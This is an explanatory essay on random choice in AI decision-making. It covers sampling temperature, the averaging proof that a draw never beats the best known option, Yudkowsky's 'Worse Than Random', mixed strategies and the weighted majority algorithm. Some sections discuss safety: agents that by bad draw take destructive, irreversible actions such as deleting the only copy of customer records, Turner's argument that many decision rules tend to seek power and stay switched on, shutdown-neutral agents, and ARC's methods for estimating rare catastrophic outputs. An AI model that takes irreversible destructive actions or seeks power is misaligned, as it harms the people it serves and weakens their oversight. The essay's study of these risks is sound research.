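# Random choice in AI decision-making: uses, dangers and coherence

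## What it means for a machine to choose by random draw

An AI system choosing among several actions can take the one it rates highest. It can also choose by random draw, in which each action has a set probability and a random number determines which one is taken. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent, a program that uses a language model and can act as well as write. The agent has received a message about a refund and can look up the order, escalate the case to a human, ask a clarifying question or deny the request. The model gives these actions scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities of 63.7, 20.2, 14.2 and 1.9 per cent. The program then uses a random number generator to draw a number between 0 and 1.

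The four probabilities divide a line of length 1 into four stretches, and the agent takes the action whose stretch contains the random number. If the number is below 0.637, the agent looks up the order. At 0.70 it escalates the case, at 0.90 it asks the clarifying question, and above about 0.981 it denies the request. If the agent runs again on the same message, it will probably get a different number and may take a different action.

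Most arguments about random choice depend on distinguishing the probabilities from the draw. Whatever the agent has learned about refunds and customers goes into the probabilities, and the random number that then selects an option contains none of it. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares the draw to a dart thrown at a segment cut into pieces. The model sets the length of each piece, and the dart is "a plain uniform variable carrying no information about language".

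Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, made the same division in the 2008 essay *Worse Than Random*. His example is a search program that looks for good solutions by examining the near neighbours of its current one and moving to one of them. Four neighbours have fitness 60, 55, 52 and 40, and the program selects them with probabilities of 80, 10, 9 and 1 per cent respectively. A programmer writes the formula that produces those percentages, and a standard library routine makes the draw. If the search performs badly, the programmer adjusts the formula rather than looking for a better source of randomness.

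Yudkowsky concluded from this that all the power lies in the formula and none in the draw. That conclusion is disputed. In a follow-up, *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Yudkowsky grants that most machine-learning researchers see nothing odd in a randomised algorithm outperforming an unrandomised one. One can distinguish the formula from the draw without accepting his conclusion.

### Policies, values and generators

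A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. A deterministic policy specifies one action ("when a customer disputes a refund, look up the order"), while a stochastic policy assigns probabilities to the possible actions. A stochastic policy can be fixed and written down in full, even though the action varies from one occasion to the next.

The usual measure for comparing policies is expected utility, the average of an option's possible values weighted by their probabilities. Suppose looking up the order settles the dispute nine times in ten, and is worth 10 when it does and 0 when it does not. Its expected utility is then 9. If escalating, asking and denying have expected utilities of 6, 5 and −20, an agent that always looks up the order averages 9 per message, while one that draws with the probabilities above averages about 7.3. The case against random choice starts from the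 fact that a weighted average can never exceed the largest value being averaged.

That comparison takes the values for granted. In practice engineers build a system to raise some score they can measure, and this proxy objective may differ from what they want. If they rate the support agent on disputes closed per hour, denying every request might score highest. "The option it rates highest" is always highest by the system's own score, and several of the arguments for drawing at random begin with doubts about that score. Aboulalaâ points out that when a language model gives a word a probability of 0.7, that number estimates how often the word comes next in similar text. It doesn't measure the model's confidence that the resulting statement is true, let alone that the resulting action is wise.

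A machine can compute its random numbers or get them from a physical process. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing described a "digital computer with a random element", which had an instruction to throw a die and store the result. He added that an observer could not normally tell such a machine from one whose choices followed the digits of π. Most software now works much like the π machine. It uses a pseudo-random generator, which computes its numbers from a starting value, called the seed, that determines all of its output. A hardware generator instead measures physical noise, such as thermal noise in a circuit.

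A choice can be random and still repeatable. Hydari and Iqbal supply a program that loads two copies of GPT-2, a small language model, gives their random number generators the same seed and has both write text. On matching software and hardware, the two texts should agree token for token (a token is the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step). For a search problem, according to *Worse Than Random*, a decent pseudo-random routine works as well as thermal noise. The essay makes an exception for adversaries, since someone who learns the seed can work out every choice in advance.

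### Temperature: the draw inside every language model

A language model already chooses by random draw, at almost every word. At each step it gives a score $z_i$ to every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities with the formula

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

and draws one token. It then appends that token to the text and repeats the whole process. The number $T$ is the sampling temperature. A low temperature concentrates probability on the top-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out. The support agent's percentages came from this formula with $T = 1$; Hydari and Iqbal simplify by treating each action as a single token. Here are the same four scores at other temperatures.

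| Action (score) | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order (2.5) | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case (1.35) | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask a question (1.0) | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request (−1.0) | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The actions rank the same in every column, but the ratio between the probabilities of any two, $e^{(z_i - z_j)/T}$, changes with temperature. Looking up the order is about 33 times as likely as denying the request at temperature 1, about 1,100 times as likely at 0.5, and less than six times as likely at 2. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) describes temperature as changing only how aggressively the software explores what the model knows, not the knowledge itself. Anthropic's early-2025 documentation for its Claude models called temperature the "amount of randomness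 injected into the response". That is a little loose, because temperature leaves the scores unchanged and controls how far the draw can stray from the highest-scoring action.

If a language model always takes the most probable token, its text comes out flat and tends to fall into loops. Aboulalaâ gives a second reason to draw at random, which is that several continuations are often correct at once. If one of them is right in 45 per cent of such contexts, a writer who used it every time would be overusing it. This is a good argument for random choice in prose, but it applies much less obviously to decisions about refunds, where one action may be better than the others every time.

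Aboulalaâ reports that, as of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set the temperature to 1.0 by default for developers, while DeepSeek uses 0.6 in its web interface. Developers can't change the temperature on some newer models. According to Google's documentation, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* ignores any custom temperature, so a developer can't make it always choose the most likely token by lowering the temperature.

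When the model runs an agent, the random draw affects what the agent does as well as how it words things. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a data agent that writes a database query for customers whose status is "active" on one run, and "active" or "pending" on another. The queries differ by only a few tokens, but that changes everything the agent does with the answer. In Yudkowsky's search program, the programmer wrote the formula for the 80, 10, 9 and 1 per cent and could change it, but nobody writes down the chance that a real support agent denies a refund. That chance is the total probability of all the strings of tokens that the software would treat as a denial, and the developer would have to run the agent many times to estimate it.

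Setting the temperature to zero nearly removes the draw. The formula would then divide by zero, so software usually takes the top-scoring token instead. But Anthropic warned developers that results at zero would not be fully deterministic. Hydari and Iqbal, following work at the company Thinking Machines Lab, trace much of the remaining variation to servers that process many users' requests in one batch. The size of the batch can change how the arithmetic is rounded, and when two tokens nearly tie, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher. This variation is not a random draw, because no formula assigned probabilities to the outcomes.

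### Reasons to choose at random

Researchers have proposed deliberate random choice for five quite different purposes.

- **Opponents.** An opponent who can predict a move can prepare for it, and a random draw makes the move unpredictable.
- **Learning.** An agent that always takes the action that looks best now may never discover that another is better, so many learning systems try a random action on a small share of their steps.
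- **Limiting optimisation.** When the score is only a proxy objective, the very highest-scoring action may be one that exploits the gap between the score and what people want, and an agent that draws from the better part of a trusted range of actions (a quantilizer) is less likely to hit on it.
- **Neutrality about shutdown.** An agent that chooses at random between a shorter and a longer run, because it prefers neither, should have no motive to pay for a change in when people switch it off.
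- **Fairness.** When several people have equal claims to something that only one can have, a lottery gives each the same chance.

The case for using random choice in learning goes back at least to Turing, who thought it "probably wise" to include a random element in a learning machine. Turing's example was a search for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can count upward from 51 or try numbers at random, which saves keeping track of those already tried. The example favours counting, which reaches the only answer, 81, on the 31st try, while random drawing with repeats would take 149 tries on average. Turing's argument needed a problem with many solutions, where repeats waste little time and a systematic search might start in a long stretch without any solutions. Turing believed that learning was such a problem, because many forms of behaviour would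 satisfy the teacher.

### The worst option, sooner or later

An agent that chooses by random draw will sometimes take the action it rates worst. The support agent scores denying the request lowest of the four actions, but at temperature 1 it still denies the request on about one message in fifty.

Small chances add up over repeated draws. If an option has probability $p$ on each draw, and the draws are independent, the chance of avoiding it once is $1 - p$ and the chance of avoiding it $n$ times running is $(1 - p)^n$. The chance that it comes up at least once is therefore

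$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.001$ and 1,000 draws, the chance of at least one such outcome is about 63 per cent. The support agent, at 1.9 per cent per message, has about an 86 per cent chance of at least one denial in its first hundred messages. Aboulalaâ applies the formula to text: if implausible tokens together hold 3 per cent of the probability at each step, a 500-token passage will almost certainly contain one, and the model then bases the rest of the passage on that token.

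When $p$, the chance that any one draw is bad, is small, the chance of at least one bad draw in $n$ draws depends almost entirely on the product $pn$. A system that makes a thousand times as many choices therefore needs a $p$ a thousand times as small to be equally safe. Keeping the chance of at least one bad draw to 1 per cent over 1,000 draws requires a $p$ of about one in 100,000. A deterministic policy that faces the same situation repeatedly has a $p$ of either 0 or 1, so it makes the mistake either never or every time.

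How much this matters depends on whether the bad option's harm can be undone. A company can reverse a wrongly denied refund, so it cares about the average number of errors, $pn$. If one bad draw does permanent damage, the relevant figure is the chance that a bad draw happens at least once.

The obvious fix is to give bad options zero probability. The temperature formula leaves every option with some chance, so language-model software usually adds a cut-off. One such cut-off, top-p sampling, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, discards the rest and rescales the probabilities of those it kept. With a threshold of 0.95, the support agent at temperature 1 keeps its first three actions, which add up to 98.1 per cent, and can no longer deny the request. At temperature 2 the first three add up to only 92.1 per cent, so denial remains possible. The cut-off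 also removes improbable options, which are not always the bad ones. If the model had wrongly given denial a 30 per cent chance, no ordinary threshold would remove it. Hydari and Iqbal recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect, which works however the agent chose them.

No cut-off resolves the other complaint, that nobody can give a reason for the particular option the draw picked. If a customer asks why the agent denied a refund, the company can use the scores and the temperature to explain why denial had a 1.9 per cent chance. If it logged the seed and everything the model received, it may even be able to replay the run and find the random number that led to the denial, say 0.99, but that number is not a reason to deny a refund. The next customer might send the same message and have the agent look up the order instead. When one prompt yields two different answers, Aboulalaâ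 writes, the cause is two independent draws and not a difference in the model's reasoning.

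## The argument that a random draw never beats the best known option

An agent that draws lots among its options does no better, on average, than it would by taking the best option in the draw. The proof is one line long. Let the agent draw option $a_i$ with probability $p_i$, and let $EU(a_i)$ be that option's expected utility by the agent's own estimates. Then

$$EU(\text{draw}) = \sum_i p_i \, EU(a_i) \;\le\; \max_i EU(a_i),$$

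because a weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it. The agent also knows which option does at least as well as the draw, since it needs the same estimates to work out what the draw is worth.

Subtracting the left side from the right gives the price of drawing:

$$\text{cost} = \sum_i p_i \left[\max_j EU(a_j) - EU(a_i)\right].$$

On average, a random draw falls short of the best known option by the sum of each option's shortfall multiplied by its chance of being drawn. Suppose an agent looks after a company's servers, and a disk is almost full.

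| Option | Expected utility | Chance in the draw | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress old logs | 9 | 70% | 0 |
| Move files to another disk | 8 | 20% | 0.2 |
| Ask an engineer | 6 | 9.9% | 0.3 |
| Delete the only copy of the customer records | −10,000 | 0.1% | 10.0 |

The draw averages about −1.5 points per decision, 10.5 below the 9 points for compressing the logs. The deletion accounts for 95 per cent of that gap, although it comes up only once in a thousand decisions. Without it, the draw would still fall about half a point short. An agent that asked an engineer every time would score 6, well above the draw.

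The result also holds beyond expected utility. Thomas Icard (2019) shows in *Why Be Random?* that it holds for any convex way of valuing draws, meaning any on which a draw is worth no more than the weighted average of its parts. It also covers agents that act over many steps. Pitis (2026) says in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that when such an agent can see the full state of its surroundings, some deterministic policy is always optimal, and the value of a stochastic policy lies between the values of the deterministic ones it mixes.

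The proof allows a draw between options that tie exactly for best, because the draw has the same expected value as each of them. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, points out that the agent can't regret such a draw afterwards either, because whatever comes up is as good as what it gave up. But the agent has no reason to prefer the draw. A coin doesn't get it out of a deadlock either, because a coin can have any bias, so allowing coins adds infinitely many options that tie with the old ones. A draw between near-ties does little harm. For example, tossing a fair coin between options worth 9 and 8.99 gives an expected value only 0.005 lower than choosing the better one.

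### The lockpicker who never learns

Yudkowsky extended this reasoning from single choices to whole algorithms. The main example in *Worse Than Random* is a combination lock with 20 numbers and four steps, which makes $20^4 = 160{,}000$ combinations. A program that keeps entering 0-0-0-0 after it fails will never open the lock. Randomness seems to fix the program, because entering a random combination each time will almost certainly open the lock eventually.

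Yudkowsky attributes the improvement to the programmer's knowledge that a combination that has failed once will fail again. If the lock changed its combination randomly every second, entering 0-0-0-0 every time would be exactly as good as guessing. A programmer who knows that the combination stays the same can do better than guessing by having the program try 0-0-0-0, then 0-0-0-1, and so on, without repeats. That search takes about 80,000 tries on average and never more than 160,000. Random guessing takes 160,000 tries on average, and about 37 per cent of the time it fails to open the lock within that many.

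Yudkowsky claims that randomness can improve an algorithm only if some step of that algorithm was doing worse than random. Someone standing in a lava pit, for example, is doing worse than random. If the average place is worth −10 and the pit −100, a jump in a random direction gains 90 on average, though it's still not the best available move.

Someone who knows why a step is bad should use that knowledge to build a better deterministic method. For example, many combination dials have some slack, so 20-45-35 opens a lock set to 22-44-33. Counting up one number at a time then wastes most of the tries, and random guessing will usually beat it. Counting in fives beats both, because each try covers 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations.

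The bad step is harder to spot in a complicated system. Yudkowsky imagines a small neural network that sees 70 blue cards and 30 red ones but predicts blue with 90 per cent probability, because training changes the network too much after each card. Its programmer shuffles in extra cards of random colour, adjusts the amount until the prediction falls to 70 per cent, and concludes that the network needed noise. The noise cancels part of the training error, but if the original cards came in a repeating pattern of seven blue and three red, the extra cards could hide it.

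Besides the exception for adversaries, Yudkowsky makes one for cases where working out which tries to skip would take more computation than it saves. A pseudo-random routine that needs little computation is then a sensible choice. Yudkowsky adds that such a routine is itself deterministic, so its success shows only that the obvious deterministic alternatives were bad.

The exception for limited computing resources is broad, because a better deterministic method may exist without anyone knowing how to find it in time. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, whom Icard quotes, wrote in 2003 that for every randomised method there is a non-randomised one that gets better results from the same data "but requires more thinking". Computer scientists ask a formal version of the question: are some problems quick to solve with random numbers but slow without them? Icard reported in 2019 that most researchers had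 come to believe there are none, at least among yes-or-no problems and under the field's usual definition of quick. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts the averaging proof but rejects Yudkowsky's wider conclusion, because a program often has to work on inputs whose probabilities nobody knows.

### Trying to beat random sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical work on AI safety, has built a research programme around a similar idea. Its November 2025 update, *Competing with sampling*, deals with random draws used to measure a system rather than to choose its actions. A tester can estimate how often an AI model produces a catastrophic output by feeding it randomly drawn inputs and counting the catastrophes. If catastrophes are very rare, the count will be zero and the tester will learn little. ARC wants to calculate the rate from the model's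 structure instead.

In its simplest example, a detector classes an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds independently for one input in a million, so the chance of a catastrophe is $(10^{-6})^3 = 10^{-18}$. A tester who didn't know this structure would need roughly $10^{18}$ random inputs to estimate that chance. A tester who knew it would still have to sample, but could estimate the three conditions separately with about three million inputs.

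ARC calls its main conjecture the matching sampling principle. If a tester averages a model's output over $N$ random inputs, the expected squared error of that average is the variance of the output divided by $N$. ARC conjectures that for every type of network there is a method that estimates the average from the network's structure, with no more error and in about the time it takes to run those $N$ inputs. The method is given an explanation of that structure, which may be about as long as the network itself and needn't make sense to a human. The reasoning is that if a network's average output differs from a simple estimate by more than chance would produce, some structure must be causing the difference, and the explanation can describe it. A footnote quotes Yudkowsky's advice about derandomising as a similar point.

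ARC aims only to match sampling because some of a network's behavior may have no structure to exploit. Its example is a circuit whose output depends on ten of its input bits and is effectively random across their 1,024 combinations. A method with time to check only 512 of them can't do much better than check those and guess the rest.

By November 2025 ARC had a method that matched sampling on one geometrical problem, estimating how often a random direction falls on the right side of all of a set of randomly placed planes. It believed it had another for networks with random weights, supported by tests and a sketch of a proof. It also had a partial solution for two-layer networks whose second layer had been trained. ARC has since developed more general methods and run a public competition on networks with random weights with AIcrowd, which hosts AI contests. So far this supports Yudkowsky in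 cases where mathematicians can analyze the structure, but the models that a tester would want to check for catastrophes are fully trained and far larger.

### Known dangers and padded lists

The server agent had rated the deletion as disastrous, at −10,000, but the draw still gave it one chance in a thousand. This is the main safety objection to random choice. A draw does little harm when the options are about equally good and the most harm when the agent has rated one of them as terrible. The agent could remove the terrible options before drawing, but the estimates it would use to do that also identify the best option, which it could simply choose.

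The loss from a random draw matters more when nobody can undo it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes a factory robot with a badly specified objective that breaks expensive equipment. The designers can correct the objective immediately, but the equipment stays broken. Although Turner was concerned with mistaken objectives, a bad draw has the same effect, and what the agent learns from it helps only if the agent can still act on it.

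A uniform draw gives every option on the list the same chance, so it uses none of the agent's knowledge of what the options are worth. The odds of picking each kind of option depend only on how many of each kind the list contains. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, letting the player open with one of five actions. If "down" is in one set and "left", "right", "jump" and "up" are in another, a uniform draw picks from the larger set four times in five, whatever the rewards are. If the list has four slightly different ways of going down alongside the other four actions, a uniform draw picks a way of going down half the time.

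Turner and Tadepalli wanted to show that many ways of making decisions, including some far from optimal, favour the larger set of outcomes. They regard this as a tendency to seek power, since an agent that stays switched on and keeps its resources usually has more outcomes open to it. One of their cases is random choice. In their simplified Pac-Man, moving left leads to a ghost and death, and moving right leads to either a cherry or an apple. Pac-Man survives two times in three if the draw is uniform over the three outcomes, but only half the time if it is uniform over the two moves. So a designer who hopes that random choice will make an agent neutral still affects the odds by choosing whether to draw from outcomes or moves.

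Draws that favour higher-scoring options have a milder version of this fault. Adding a copy of an option to the list shifts the probabilities of all the others, though the agent can do nothing it couldn't do before. *LESS is More* (2020) calls this the duplicates problem. The temperature formula used in language models has it too. Pitis derives that formula from a few principles, mainly that the relative odds of two actions shouldn't depend on what else is available, and accepts that this principle fails when some actions are near-copies. Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) point out in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* that spreading probability over actions does not spread it over outcomes if several actions do the same thing.

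In *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads*, Ahmmed and Tuhin (2026) measured the problem in Laya-421M, a small model that takes a message and a list of options and gives each option a probability. In one test, a customer asked about the interest rate and annual fee on a credit card. With four options, the model gave 91 per cent to the right one, an enquiry about card terms, and 3 per cent to finding a cash machine. Ahmmed and Tuhin then added five paraphrases of the cash-machine option. The probability of the right answer fell to 17 per cent, and the six cash-machine options together were given 82 per cent.

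The larger number of options explains only part of that fall. If each paraphrase had scored the same as the original and the other scores had not changed, the right answer would have dropped to about 79 per cent. The rest comes from changes in the scores. Laya processes all the options together, and Ahmmed and Tuhin found that many similar wrong options can raise each other's scores and disrupt the right one's. This also harms a system that always takes the top option. On a set of 100 queries, Laya's top choice was right 88 per cent of the time with clean lists and 56 per cent with five paraphrases added. Exact copies that leave the scores unchanged can't alter which option scores highest, so they mislead only an agent that draws at random.

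One remedy is to divide each option's weight by the number of near-copies it has. The system then has to judge which options are effectively the same, so the draw again depends on some knowledge. For Laya, the correction alone restored none of the 32 decisions that the paraphrases had flipped, because the scores had already changed.

### Does a Bayesian ever need to randomise?

Statisticians argued about this long before AI researchers did. In 1935, Ronald Fisher held that experimenters should assign treatments at random, because nobody can list all the hidden differences between subjects that might affect the result. Bayesian statisticians, who express all their uncertainty as probabilities, find this advice hard to justify. By the averaging proof, an experimenter who has a probability for everything can expect some particular assignment to be at least as informative as a random one.

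Icard gives an example in which an experimenter must split four patients into a treatment pair and a control pair. The experimenter is certain that only one trait could affect the outcome and that two of the patients have it. The best design puts one of those two in each pair, and there are four ways to do that. Choosing among those four at random is harmless, but choosing at random among all six possible splits has a one-in-three chance of putting both patients with the trait in the same pair.

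Berry and Kadane (1997), in *Optimal Bayesian Randomization*, call it a "standard result that Bayesians need not randomize". But Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012), in *Randomization in a Bayesian Perspective*, reject the conclusion that randomisation is worthless, which they attribute to applying Bayesian theory naively. Both positions can hold, because randomising can help when more than one person is involved. A drug company may completely trust its own choice of treatment group, for example, but a regulator has no reason to. In Berry and Kadane's model, several parties make different decisions and observe different data, and randomising is strictly the best procedure. Leonard Savage, a Bayesian pioneer, had suggested in 1962 that the need for randomisation lies in "the imperfection of actual people" and perhaps in there being more than one of them (quoted in *In Defense of Randomization*).

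*Arguments for randomizing* (1983) gives a reason to randomize that applies even to someone working alone. A sophisticated bettor on draws from an urn would insist on mixing the balls first, because otherwise the bettor couldn't assign the usual probabilities to the draws. Mixing creates the known probabilities that the averaging proof assumes.

### What the proof takes for granted

The averaging proof compares options by whatever probabilities the agent holds, so wrong probabilities don't refute it. If they are badly wrong, the option that looks best may be a poor one, but a draw based on the same estimates has no general advantage. An agent with no definite probabilities is a harder case. Zollman describes a traveller choosing between a short flight with a tight connection and a long flight with a safe one. She thinks the chance of a delay is somewhere between 20 and 70 per cent and can't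 narrow it down. The short flight is worth 1 if all goes well and 0 if she misses the connection. Suppose the long flight is worth 0.2 if the short flight would have been on time and 0.8 if it would have been delayed.

| Choice | If the chance of delay is 20% | If it is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Short flight | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Long flight | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Fair coin | 0.56 | 0.46 |

If she wants the highest guaranteed expected utility, she should toss the coin, since its worst figure is 0.46, compared with 0.30 for the short flight and 0.32 for the long one. The averaging proof still holds in each column, where one of the flights beats the coin, but she doesn't know which column she is in. Zollman finds the result uncomfortable. Once the coin has picked the short flight, her guarantee drops to 0.30. She would then like to toss again or to have booked the long flight, so she has to prefer not knowing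 what she has chosen.

The utilities can be wrong too. If the agent's score is only a proxy for what its makers care about, some option is still at least as good as the random draw by the makers' standard, but the agent can't identify it by looking for the highest score. This weakens the advice to take the highest-rated option, although the mathematical result still holds.

Some designers instead change how a draw is valued. A common method in machine learning adds a bonus for unpredictability, equal to the entropy of the draw's probabilities, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, divided by a constant $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$ and two options worth 9 and 8, the best policy by this measure takes the first 73 per cent of the time and the second 27 per cent. Its value including the bonus is 9.31, more than either option alone. Pitis interprets the bonus as the value of being able to choose for oneself. But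 the agent collects an average reward of 8.73, and Pitis notes that this average never falls as $\beta$ rises and the policy becomes less random. Someone who wants only the collected reward still does better by always taking the option worth 9.

Limited memory is a more serious problem for the proof, because it can make a draw better by the agent's own standard. In Icard's example, a coin lands heads either 99 or 90 per cent of the time, with both equally likely. An agent watches the tosses and guesses which coin it is, but it can remember only its current guess. The best deterministic rule is to guess "99" until the first tail and "90" from then on. Since even the 99 per cent coin eventually shows a tail, this rule is right about 68 per cent of the time after 100 tosses, 57 per cent after 200, and hardly better than chance after 500. If the agent instead switches back to "99" with a probability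 of about 3 per cent whenever it sees a head, it is right about 77 per cent of the time after the first few dozen tosses, however long it watches.

The random switch is a crude substitute for counting. With one bit of memory, the agent can't record how many heads it has seen, but if it has a small chance of switching back on each head, a long run of heads will probably change its guess. The averaging argument fails here because no deterministic rule of the same size behaves this way, so the random rule isn't a mixture of rules the agent could have followed.

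The same thing happens to a driver who will pass 35 stop signs on empty roads. At each sign there is a 10 per cent chance that a hidden patrol officer will fine anyone who drives through, and a fine costs 20. Stopping $K$ times costs $1.1^K$ in wear on the car. Purely as arithmetic, the best plan is to skip three signs, for an expected cost of 27.1. A driver who can't remember earlier signs has to treat every sign alike. Stopping every time costs 28.1 and never stopping costs 71, while skipping each sign with a probability of 10 per cent costs 27.4. The random draw is therefore better than always stopping, but only by 0.7, and a driver who could keep count would do better still by skipping exactly three signs. The best-known case of this kind is an absent-minded driver who can't tell two turnings apart.

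Finally, the proof assumes that an action has the same value whether the agent chose it outright or drew it at random. Zollman imagines a host offering two cookies, one large and one small. The host will think a guest greedy for taking the large one and falsely modest for taking the small one, but will approve of a guest who tosses a coin. Getting the large cookie by a toss is then worth more than simply taking it, so the value of the toss is not an average of the values of the two direct choices. The assumption also fails in rock-paper-scissors if the opponent learns the player's policy before moving. The opponent can then beat any fixed move every time, for example by playing paper against "always rock", but can only break even on average against a uniform draw.

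## Random choice against opponents, predictors and unknown inputs

In rock-paper-scissors, choosing at random is better than any fixed choice against an opponent who can study the player, because the more predictable a move is, the easier it is to beat. If a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, playing each move with probability one third guarantees an average score of 0, whatever the opponent does.

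A plan that assigns probabilities to moves is a mixed strategy. The exact probabilities matter. If the agent plays rock 40 per cent of the time and the other two moves 30 per cent each, an opponent who always plays paper wins 40 per cent of the rounds, loses 30 per cent and gains 0.1 per round on average. Choosing each move with equal probability guarantees an average of 0, but the agent still averages 0 against someone who always plays rock, when always playing paper would win every round.

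The right probabilities are usually unequal. Suppose a guard can watch only one of two storerooms. A thief who finds room A unguarded takes goods worth 3, and one who finds room B unguarded takes goods worth 1.

| Guard's plan | Loss if the thief tries A | Loss if the thief tries B | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always watch A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always watch B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Watch A with probability 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

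The random plan has a lower worst loss than either fixed plan. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that a best mixture exists for every two-player game with finitely many moves in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If $u_{ij}$ is the first player's payoff when the first player makes move $i$ and the second makes move $j$, then

$$\max_p \min_j \sum_i p_i u_{ij} \;=\; \min_q \max_i \sum_j q_j u_{ij}.$$

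The left side is the most that the first player can guarantee by choosing probabilities $p$, and the right side is the least that the second player can hold the first to by choosing probabilities $q$. Both players can publish their probabilities without losing anything, but they have to keep the result of the draw secret until both have moved.

Yudkowsky accepts all this. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, he observes that the same sequence of moves is good when it comes from quantum noise and bad when it comes from a program the opponent has read. On this account, randomizing makes the opponent's intelligence useless without making the player any smarter. Yudkowsky treats such opponents as a rare exception, but an opponent can exploit predictable moves without being superintelligent or reading anyone's source code. For example, a person who keeps losing at rock-paper-scissors can break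 even on average by using dice to choose moves.

### The weighted majority algorithm

The harder case for Yudkowsky is a standard machine-learning method. It has no visible opponent, yet a proof seems to show that random choice improves it. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced the method, and Yudkowsky follows Avrim Blum's 1996 version of the proofs.

A program has to answer yes or no over many rounds, for example about whether a photograph of a forest shows a camouflaged tank. It can consult $n$ experts, which may be other programs. Any of them may be wrong, and nobody knows which is best. The program works like this:

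1. It gives every expert a weight of 1.
2. In each round it adds up the weights of the experts that answer yes and of those that answer no, and gives the answer with the larger total.
3. When it learns the truth, it halves the weight of every expert that was wrong.

If nine of 16 equally weighted experts are wrong, the program makes a mistake and the total weight falls from 16 to 11.5. In general, a mistake means that at least half of the weight was on the wrong answer, so the halving removes at least a quarter of the total. After $M$ mistakes, the total is at most $n(3/4)^M$. An expert that has made only $m$ mistakes still has a weight of $(1/2)^m$, and the total can't be smaller than that. So

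$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^m \le n\left(\tfrac34\right)^M, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad M \le \frac{m + \log_2 n}{\log_2 (4/3)} \approx 2.41\,(m + \log_2 n).$$

The randomised version keeps the same weights and changes only the answer. If three quarters of the weight is on yes, it answers yes with a probability of 75 per cent. Let $F_i$ be the share of the weight that is on the wrong answer in round $i$. The chance of a mistake in that round is then $F_i$, and the halving multiplies the total weight by $1 - F_i/2$. The best expert's weight again sets a floor:

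$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^m \le n \prod_i \left(1 - \tfrac12 F_i\right).$$

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that $-\ln(1-x)$ is at least $x$, gives a limit on the expected number of mistakes:

$$\sum_i F_i \;\le\; 2m\ln 2 + 2 \ln n \;\approx\; 1.39\,m + 2\ln n.$$

If the best of 16 experts makes 20 mistakes, the deterministic bound is about 58 mistakes and the randomised bound is about 33. The randomised bound applies to the average over the program's random draws, so an unlucky run can exceed it.

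This looks like a gain from noise. The program isn't exploring, because it learns the truth in every round whatever it answers, and the weights change in the same way under both versions. The proof also doesn't depend on the experts being bad. Blum's explanation is that the draw "dilutes the worst case". The worst case for the deterministic program is a round in which the experts who are wrong hold slightly more than half of the weight. It is then certain to make a mistake, and it removes only about a quarter of the weight. The randomised program gets such a round right nearly half the time.

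### Where the gain comes from

Yudkowsky replies that the improvement comes from the proof's assumption about what an enemy knows. A bound that holds for every sequence of photographs must hold even for one chosen by an enemy who can predict the program perfectly. In the randomised proof, the enemy knows the probabilities but not the draws. Yudkowsky imagines giving the enemy a copy of the random numbers. The better bound then no longer holds, even though the program uses the same generator and makes the same predictions.

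He adds that two upper bounds can't rank two algorithms. One program might have a proven limit of 1,000 errors and another a limit of 100, yet both might make eight in practice, and a better proof might later lower the 1,000 to 90. This is correct in general, but it doesn't refute the weighted majority result. Suppose half the experts always answer yes, half always answer no, and an enemy makes the truth the opposite of whatever the deterministic program is about to answer. After 40 rounds the program has made 40 mistakes, while the experts in one of the two groups have each made at most 20, because exactly one group is wrong in each round. No proof could therefore bring the deterministic limit for 20 expert mistakes below 40. The randomised limit with 16 experts is 33, so the random draw is better against that enemy.

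Without an opponent, the deterministic version can easily do better than the randomised one. Yudkowsky predicts that it will do so on most real problems, provided that some experts are right more than half the time. For example, if 15 equally weighted experts are each right 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 79 per cent of the time. The randomised version answers yes with a probability equal to the share of yes votes. This is the same as following one expert chosen at random, so it is right only 60 per cent of the time. Randomising helps when the experts' errors coincide, so that a little over half of the weight is on the wrong answer round after round.

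Aaronson accepts Yudkowsky's explanation of where the gain comes from but considers the gain real. He argues that planning for an enemy covers inputs whose probabilities nobody knows. In his example, exactly a quarter of the bits in a string of $n$ bits are 1s, all in the same half, and the task is to say whether that is the left or the right half. Any deterministic rule for choosing which bits to check may find only 0s in its first $n/4$ checks, so with a million bits it may need 250,001 checks. A program that checks positions at random has a one-in-four chance of finding a 1 on each check, so it needs four checks on average, whatever the string.

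Yudkowsky could correctly reply that the deterministic program also needs only a few checks on average if the strings are random, as the averaging proof shows. The disagreement is about where the randomness has to come from. A program that picks its positions at random doesn't need the strings to be random.

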